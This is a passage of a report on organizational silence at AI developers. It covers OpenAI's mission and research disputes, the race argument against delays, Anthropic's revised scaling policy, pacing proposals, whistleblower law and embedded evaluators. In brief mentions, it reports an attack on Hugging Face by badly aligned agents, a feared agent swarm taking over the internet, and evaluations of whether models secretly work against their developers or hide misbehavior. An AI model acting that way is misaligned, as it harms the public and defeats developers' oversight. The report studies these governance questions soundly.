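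OpenAI's explanation, according to Gioino, is that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". OpenAI's 2020 filing in California partly supports this. It quoted a partnership agreement that gave the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". OpenAI therefore had two official versions of its mission that year, and the new sentence is close to the one in the agreement, but that version also included the word "safe". The agreement also advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

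The change shows what OpenAI was willing to put in a legal document, but not why it made the change or what staff thought of it. A lawyer may have drafted the sentence, and few researchers read their employer's tax returns. OpenAI continued to mention safety on its website, and it gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers found problems in testing. That decision came nearly a year after the shorter statement became public, and anyone who predicted OpenAI's conduct from the missing word would have got it wrong. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), cautions that the tax forms are a poor way to show how far OpenAI's work serves its charitable mission.

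A shorter mission statement can still take an argument away from staff. An employee who thought a launch was only about revenue could once have quoted the promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Mayer and colleagues' surveys suggest that moral arguments work better when they fit the company's stated mission, but "benefits all of humanity" fits a demand for an early launch as well as it fits a request for more testing. Ebrahim also expects it to be harder to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it.

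### The dispute over economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees had left over this. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in an internal farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the accusation.

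Soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff on Slack that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. According to Futurism, he explained that OpenAI had put AI into the world and was therefore "expected to take agency for the outcomes". He said he did not mean that staff should avoid these subjects.

Kwon's argument is moral, so it fits the mission explanation better than the product language one. It is also reasonable, since a company that causes a problem should do more than describe it. But an economist could take it to mean that she needs a solution before she publishes research on a problem, much like the unspoken rule that people need solid data or a solution before they speak up to a boss. Widespread loss of office jobs has no ready solution, so an economist who forecasts it might wait a long time to publish.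 Kwon's message shows how a senior executive justified the policy, but not how economists understood it or whether anyone withdrew a paper because of it.

The team's place in the company could also have made it cautious. Its head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who was known for political damage control. Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. A manager responsible for the company's reputation would probably welcome that result more than an estimate of lost jobs, even if he never asked anyone to change a number.

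Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had given a less sinister reason for similar limits in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI was so prominent, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He wanted more freedom to publish but still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work. Slow, cautious review can keep results from the public even when nobody wants to hide them.

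OpenAI has also warned publicly about possible economic harm, so the subject is not forbidden there. In *The Participation Economy*, it says that AI could strengthen the position of the largest institutions if only they can afford the best systems. About three dozen OpenAI researchers worked with the policy team on proposals for spreading AI's economic benefits, according to The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal*. But a company that sells AI can more easily publish a warning about unequal access than a count of the jobs its products have eliminated, and work with a policy team is close to the kind of research Cunningham complained about.

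Gizmodo, eWeek and Futurism all rely on WIRED, so their agreement adds little support. Cunningham's message is stronger evidence, because he wrote it at the time for colleagues who knew the team's work. It shows that he thought the research was turning into advocacy and said so inside the company, at least when he left.

The published papers cannot show who is right. Suppose a team publishes eight papers on AI's benefits and two on its harms. It may have finished ten of each and withheld two on benefits and eight on harms. Or it may have finished sixteen on benefits and four on harms, and published half of each. In the first case the company suppressed results. In the second the economists mostly studied benefits, perhaps because they had learned which questions were welcome. Only a list of the studies the team proposed, finished and released would distinguish the two cases, though it would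 omit questions nobody thought to ask.

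## The argument that slowing down lets worse actors win

A manager can accept everything a researcher says about a model's dangers and still refuse to delay its release, on the grounds that a less careful competitor would get ahead. The argument is serious, and its proponents include people who care about safety as well as people who want to ship a product.

### The case against slowing down alone

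Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a clear version of this argument. Several companies are building very capable AI, so the danger to the public depends on all of them. If one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the newest models.

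Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extends the argument to governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also thinks a leading company can improve its rivals through a "Race to the Top", in which they adopt the safety methods it publishes and copy the practices that attract good staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says this works best for the company in front, though he admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field. He denies that a "Race to the Top" means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

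One careful company cannot remove the danger by leaving the field. If Anthropic had closed in 2025, OpenAI's models could still have attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Whether a careful company should ever slow down by itself is harder to answer, and depends on several quantities that people who make this argument usually leave vague.

### When a delay lowers the total risk

Let q be the chance that this company leads the field when AI becomes dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. (In the earlier rule for when to speak, q was the chance of a penalty.) Let r be the risk of catastrophe if it leads, and s the risk if another developer does. The total risk is

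q × r + (1 − q) × s

A safety delay cuts r by d, because the company uses the time to fix things, and cuts q by e, because rivals keep working. The delay lowers the total risk only if

(q − e) × d > e × (s − r)

Judging this argument requires comparing the safety gained if the company still leads after a delay with the risk added by making it more likely that a more dangerous developer leads.

| Case | q | e | d | s − r | (q − e) × d | e × (s − r) | Delay |
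|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss of position | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | helps |
| Large loss, worse rivals | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | harms |
| Everyone delays together | 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0 | helps |

These numbers are invented. In the first case the delay lowers the total risk by 0.45 percentage points, and in the second it raises it by 1.6 points. Even with rivals as dangerous as those in the second case, a delay would lower the total risk if it reduced the company's chance of leading by less than about 7 points. So someone who argues that a delay would do harm because rivals are worse also has to show that it would substantially reduce the company's chance of leading.

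The formula treats s as fixed, but rivals may react. Suppose that, as in the Race to the Top, the company in the second case publishes what it learned during the delay, and its rivals use it to cut their own risk. One of them now has an 80% chance of leading, so the delay lowers the total risk if they cut their risk by more than 2 percentage points.

Competition can also change r. A careful company that shortens its tests to keep up with a careless one becomes more like it, and s − r shrinks. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related objection to Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic draws other companies into racing for superintelligence as well as for better safety practices, and he thinks even the best practices are still far from adequate. If he is right, a company's effort to stay in front may raise s, even though it is meant to lower it.

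### Who can check the numbers

Staff can check some of these terms much better than others. Safety researchers see test results and security flaws, so they may know more than their executives about r and d. Anyone can roughly estimate q from published benchmark scores, but these leave out models that rivals have not yet released. The harm from a delay, e, depends on those unreleased models, and s depends on how rivals behave in private. A researcher who has just joined from a competitor may have a good idea of both e and s, but most staff have to trust their leaders' judgment.

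Leaders have an obvious reason to judge their own companies generously. If Anthropic and OpenAI each believed the other was more dangerous, at least one would be wrong, but both would have an argument against slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed to set.

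Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a formal model of such a race, in which each team chooses its own safety precautions. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The danger can rise with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each would mind another team's victory. The simpler formula takes a company's low opinion of its rivals as given, but in the race model such opinions lead every team to cut its precautions, which helps create the danger the teams fear from each other.

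Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety to give up to catch up. Better information about rivals would help staff check the race argument, but it could also make the race more dangerous.

### Why the argument gives no reason to stay silent

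The formula applies only to delay, and an employee who voices a concern has not delayed anything. If she takes ten minutes of a meeting to describe a failed test, rivals gain practically nothing. With e at zero, the condition becomes q × d > 0, so a concern that might make the model safer is worth hearing. The concern may also lead to a repair that doesn't affect the schedule. An employee who objects publicly could reveal a training method that a competitor wants, but she can describe most dangers without doing that.

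Leaders who believe the race argument need more candor from their staff than leaders who don't, because silence about their own company's problems makes it look like the safer winner. Suppose they put their own risk at 0.05 and their rivals' at 0.15. The difference is 0.1, as in the second case, which gives them a strong reason to press on. But their researchers have seen test failures that would put r at 0.14 and have not mentioned them. The true difference is 0.01, so the harm on the right side falls from 0.02 to 0.002. That is less than the 0.004 on the left, so the delay would have helped.

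### How it could discourage objections anyway

People do not always respond to an argument logically, and they may begin to see an objection as help for the other side. Participants in the experiments with Israelis punished that kind of deviation more heavily. A researcher who asks for a month's delay is asking for something her company's competitors would also welcome, even if she has never thought about them. Burris found that managers already tend to see people who challenge existing practices as less loyal, and a race gives managers a specific reason for that suspicion.

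Leaders who believe their rivals are dangerous also require stronger evidence before they act on a concern. In the earlier launch example, a 2% chance of harm was enough to justify a delay with a loss of 1 unit. If a leader adds 4 units for the advantage rivals would gain, the threshold rises to 10%. The higher threshold is reasonable if the leader is right about the rivals, but the researcher now has to meet a standard that depends on something she can't observe.

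Amodei seemed to express such a standard in January, when he criticized people who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes and disputes the passage. An employee with a half-formed worry might wonder whether Amodei would think of her that way, though he was writing about the public debate and the passage is not evidence of how he treats employees.

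The argument can also postpone the question of whether to slow down indefinitely. A company that is behind would fall further behind, and one that is slightly ahead could lose its lead. Amodei had another reason to put off a pause in 2023, when he thought models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He may well have been right, but an employee who hears a different good reason every year could conclude that the answer will always be no, and stop asking out of resignation rather than fear.

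People may also feel less concern to begin with. Albert Bandura used the term "advantageous comparison" for making harmful conduct seem acceptable by comparing it with something worse. An engineer whose team tests a model for five days may feel fairly comfortable if she believes a rival tests for two. Five days may be far too short even if she is right about the rival, but as with ethical fading, she would have no concern to withhold.

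Anthropic's policy sensibly guards against this habit. It commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk other developers already create.

These effects are all inferences from studies of other workplaces and from the structure of the argument. Direct evidence would be an employee describing a particular concern she withheld because a delay would help a rival, or meeting records in which people stopped objecting once somebody mentioned competitors. The closest example in the private interviews is a person who told Gladstone AI that their lab was lax because it did not want to slow down, but that person was describing the lab's conduct and had not necessarily kept quiet about it. The race argument may therefore silence many people at AI developers, or hardly any.

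### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The argument visibly affected company policy in February 2026. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, no longer included that commitment.

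Anthropic cited the collective action problem as its reason for changing the policy. The old policy had promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The new one separates what the company expects to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and in it the company says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes a TIME interview in which Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

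People disagree about how firm Anthropic's promise to pause had been. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. One reader of the post on the forum LessWrong quoted an earlier promise to delay "if needed" and thought it would be odd if this had carried an unstated exception for cases where rivals did not delay.

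Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of a situation that it acknowledges "has not yet arisen", in which a careful company stops and careless ones race past. Skeptics may also be suspicious of the timing. Two weeks earlier, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company had decided that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise when it might soon have constrained the company. That does not reveal the motive, since a company that sincerely thought the promise was a mistake would also have wanted to correct it before it applied.

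The version in force from April still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate much of AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
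- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither rule covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case people worry about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so.

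The revision took away an argument that staff could use. A researcher who thought the safeguards were inadequate could once have said "we promised to pause", appealing only to the company's own rules. Now she would often have to argue about competitors as well. Some of her colleagues may feel the loss personally, because Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic for some responsible practice it was known for. The employees at the small advertising firm judged their chief executive by values he had announced, and some at Anthropic may do the same.

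The new policy also gives her a written argument she can dispute. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other developers create anyway, its report must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how that affected its decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report, and they receive the internal feedback on it. Many staff can read the unredacted version, so people who used to work at a rival can challenge a doubtful claim about that company that might have passed without objection in a meeting.

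### Amodei's call for a slower race

On September 12, Amodei argued that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

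The proposal has three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

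The essay is compatible with the race argument. Amodei says coordination would give developers time while letting them keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. In the formula, this would bring e close to zero. Embedded evaluators would help because a company is more likely to wait if somebody it trusts can confirm that its rivals are waiting too. The evaluators might also give staff a better idea of s than their own executives can.

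Other leaders responded quickly. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw the "right path forward" in the essay. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman accepted the proposal for evaluators and said the need to pace the frontier had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks.

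Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Rival executives also give up little by agreeing while the difficult steps depend on somebody else.

Anthropic then took some steps that set it back, without waiting for its rivals. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

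The delay had some measurable results. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The total doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many of them employees had already reported. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety and security, but that smaller research continued during the delay and recovered part of the lost time.

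Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it to help build better ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and Reuters saw the difference as a sign of commercial pressure. Even with these steps, the company may be moving faster than before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the previous year. At that speed, a year of progress at the old pace takes six months, or about seven and a half months with a six-week delay.

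### Whether agreement from the top helps dissenters

Some employees had spoken before their leaders did. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning days before the essay. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, replied that Coxon was right and estimated the chance of catastrophe within ten years at above 10%. Hubinger endorsed a departing critic while still employed, so at least one senior person did not need the chief executive's permission to speak, though Trent regards all this as marketing.

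The essay could make dissent easier for less senior staff by giving them less to fear and a better chance of being heard. A researcher who wants more time can now quote Amodei, or Altman if she works at OpenAI, and colleagues will find it harder to call her disloyal or naive.

Leaders can also defuse an objection by agreeing with it. Suppose an employee says that the company should not train its next model yet. An executive replies that he shares her concern, which is why the company is asking governments to limit the speed of development. He may be sincere, but he has responded to an objection about his own decision by talking about one that governments would make. If they refuse, he can still use the race argument as a reason to continue. Her complaint also loses some force because he seems to be on her side. Even the vocabulary overlaps, since "Pacing the Frontier" is also the name of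 an open letter by employees of AI developers.

Which effect is stronger depends on what leaders do when the others won't join them. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The six-week delay gives staff a precedent for asking the company to wait even if others don't. If staff heard only calls for legislation, they would have more reason to think that their objections had led only to a policy campaign.

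In November, after both chief executives had endorsed a slower pace, employees still had doubts about releasing the newest models, so the essay did not quiet all dissent. A better test of its effect would compare how often staff questioned particular training runs and launches before and after September 12. If they argued more about laws and less about their own company's next model after that date, the endorsement probably quieted some of their dissent.

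## Contracts, reporting policies and whistleblower law

Whether an employee can safely object depends partly on her contract, her company's policy on raising concerns, and the law where she works. These are easier to study than employees' fear of speaking up, at least when companies publish their contracts and policies.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or mention that they had made the promise. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

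People who have left a company can usually speak more freely than those who stay, because their former employer can no longer demote or dismiss them. OpenAI's exit terms took away much of that freedom. One critical post could cost someone with $2 million in vested shares as much as several years' salary. Because the terms were secret, they also misled outsiders, who saw people leave OpenAI without complaining but didn't know they had a financial reason to keep quiet.

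Altman said that the equity clause embarrassed him and that OpenAI had never used it. The clause could still have silenced people, since they could not know whether the company would enforce it. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman later said that in May of that year OpenAI had removed both the power to revoke equity and the duty to stay silent.

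In July 2024, an anonymous complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requested an investigation of OpenAI's agreements with employees. Luskin (2024), a law firm's press release, called the agreements illegal because they blocked employees from taking concerns to federal regulators. The complaint also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. These are one side's allegations, but SEC rules forbid companies to impede reports to the agency, and the SEC has fined a company over restrictive contract wording without finding that anyone had enforced it.

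Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. An employee who turns down severance loses only an extra payment, whereas OpenAI's terms threatened pay that people had already earned.

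### What the reporting policies promise

A company can evidently run a reporting hotline while demanding silence from departing staff. According to OpenAI (2026), the company opened an anonymous reporting service called the Integrity Line in April 2024, a month before its exit terms became public. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI pointed to this service in June, when current and former employees of AI companies asked for better protection in the "Right to Warn" letter.

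OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. Anthropic's best-known procedure covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version of that policy set out how staff could report them. The table compares the three procedures.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the scaling policy (2024 terms) |
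|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for OpenAI | The same people | Staff |
| On what | Breaches of law or company policy, and workplace dangers | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Possible breaches of the policy |
| To whom | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Normal discussions, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | The executive in charge of the policy, or board members if the report is about that executive |
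| Anonymously | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What follows | A reply within about two business days, an investigation if the allegation is credible, and normally an update within 30 days | A review, and notice when it ends | An investigation, and correction if the report proves right |

OpenAI defines a safety concern broadly. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the concern "needs to be further addressed", and the examples include gaps in launch processes and risks from new capabilities. This contradicts the unspoken rule that people need solid data or a solution before they speak up. Employees can also go to Compliance at any time without their manager's permission.

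OpenAI's follow-up to a concern is weaker. The Compliance team and experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. They may send the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it.

Suppose a company plans to test a new model for two weeks before using it to help train the next one. A researcher thinks two weeks is too short to reveal hidden misbehavior. No law sets a minimum, the plan fits the company's published rules, and she has no test result to support her. If she reported her concern at OpenAI, Compliance could find that the head of safety had considered the risk and chosen two weeks anyway. Her report would then change nothing, even though everyone had followed the policy. This arrangement is arguably reasonable, because compliance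 staff aren't qualified to overrule safety experts on a technical question. But it does little to encourage employees who stay silent because they think nobody will act.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to criticize poor work, but Burris found that they tend to give lower ratings to people who challenge existing practices. An employee who gets a lower rating after objecting would struggle to prove retaliation.

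The same policy also defines misconduct to include unauthorized disclosures to third parties and the unauthorized use of "alternative communication channels". Employees who discuss a failed test in an encrypted group chat could therefore be breaking the rules, depending on what they reveal. They may always take concerns to regulators, law enforcement and Congress without telling OpenAI first, but the policy does not give them the same freedom to contact journalists or safety nonprofits.

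OpenAI asks contractors to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A data worker who fears losing assignments may therefore have to complain to the company that assigns their work.

A promise in a policy may also be hard to enforce. AIWI, the whistleblower nonprofit, notes that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly say so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally, so this figure does not show that doing so is riskier. If 95% of whistleblowers reported internally and made up 90% of the cases, their risk would be about half that of people who reported externally.

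### The campaign to publish policies

When AIWI began its campaign in July 2025, only OpenAI, among the six companies it targeted, had published its reporting policy. OpenAI had done so after criticism of its exit agreements. AIWI argues that staff and the public cannot rely on a system they cannot assess. It asks companies to publish their policies first, then data on how well their reporting systems work.

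Anthropic still described its whistleblowing policy as private in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which records companies' own answers. It has since published a policy covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to check compliance through monitoring and through internal and external reviews, but had no details of what the company would measure. AIWI also found the policy's relationship to Anthropic's rules on other violations confusing, and wanted to know the legal basis for the company's view that the law protects people who make these reports from retaliation.

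The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compares what companies make public. Alibaba, for example, tells employees in its code of ethics to report breaches of law or company policy to a compliance officer, and promises not to retaliate. This policy would not help the researcher with the two-week worry, because nobody has broken a rule. Such comparisons measure openness rather than quality, so a company with a poor public policy would score better than one with a good private policy. Publication still lets people compare employers before they accept a job, and lets outsiders find clauses like OpenAI's exception for performance management.

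### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a section on whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. It protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or can investigate. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

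- The developer has broken the act.
- Its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The act bans contracts that prevent these employees from making such reports, so a company could not use an exit agreement to stop them. Large developers must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports, with monthly updates. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

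This protection excludes many staff. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A product engineer who hears that someone skipped a test would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Staff can therefore lawfully report a company for breaking a precise promise, but they have very little to report if the promise is vague. When Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, its staff may have lost legal as well as moral grounds to object if the company did not pause.

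In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the attorney general criticized the company's "internal culture". His office also receives SB 53 reports, so employees have some reason to think it would be willing to act on one. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the act, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

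New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulates developers but has no whistleblower section. Staff in New York depend on the state's general labor law, which is broader than SB 53 in some ways. The labor law covers former employees and many contractors, whatever their job, and protects reports of practices that pose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if those practices are legal.

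In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A researcher could argue that two weeks of testing does not meet this duty, which might make the practice unlawful. OpenAI's terms for the EU protect good-faith reports even when it is unclear how the law applies. They also state that EU law may protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. These terms apply only in member states where the company has at least 50 employees, so they offer little protection to a researcher in San Francisco.

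The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in September to pass the bill by unanimous consent. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger.

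Congress could also replace the state laws. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a June 2026 House draft that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state rules about AI development. The sponsors later split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that one sponsor's office confirmed federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the block without the protections, some staff could have fewer rights than they do now. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what the party will do about AI.

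### A concern supported only by judgment

A useful way to check all these rules is to apply them to the researcher who thinks two weeks of testing is too short, because many important worries about future models will resemble hers.

| Rule | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Yes, if she raises the concern inside the company or with an outside authority |
| Anthropic's 2024 terms for the scaling policy | Probably not, because the plan breaks no rule in it |
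| California's SB 53 | Only if her job covers these risks and she reasonably believes that the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
| New York's labor law | Only if she reasonably believes that the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU whistleblower rules | Perhaps, if she reasonably believes that the testing falls short of the AI Act |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not yet law, and it would depend on whether the danger was specific |

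She would have the most trouble showing that the danger is "specific." She thinks the model may be hiding something, but she doesn't know what and would need more testing to find out. The laws also set no figure for how likely the harm must be. By the earlier threshold calculation, a 5% chance can easily justify a delay, but she wouldn't know whether a judge would call that a substantial danger until she had reported, lost her job and sued.

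Whistleblower law does not protect every sincere disagreement, because if it did, any employee who had once criticized a launch could challenge a later dismissal, and companies might avoid hiring people who argue. But this limit means the law gives the most help to people with evidence of lawbreaking, and much less to those who see a danger before there is a rule about it.

### Outside assessors as a route for staff knowledge

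An embedded evaluator could be easier to approach than a regulator. A researcher could mention a worry without accusing anyone of a crime, and the evaluator could ask other teams whether they had noticed something similar.

This depends on who may talk to the assessor and what the assessor may publish. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. According to a Reuters report cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, OpenAI and Anthropic later sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

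Anthropic announced its terms for METR on October 15. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has described its terms in the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months |
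| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Approved staff can talk to Apollo, which must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
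| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. METR had also proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which matter because an employee may say much less with a manager in the room.

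Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the clause that matters most for organizational silence. It bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to Apollo's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

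If an employee tells Apollo that her team skipped a test, the assessors can check the records for it and publish what they find. They can do much less with the researcher who thinks two weeks is too short, because records can't show whether she is right. OpenAI could confirm that she holds this view, but has little reason to. Requiring confirmation keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of a public report, but it also excludes the early, uncertain concerns that the law doesn't protect. A request for confirmation could also reveal who spoke if only a few people knew about the matter.

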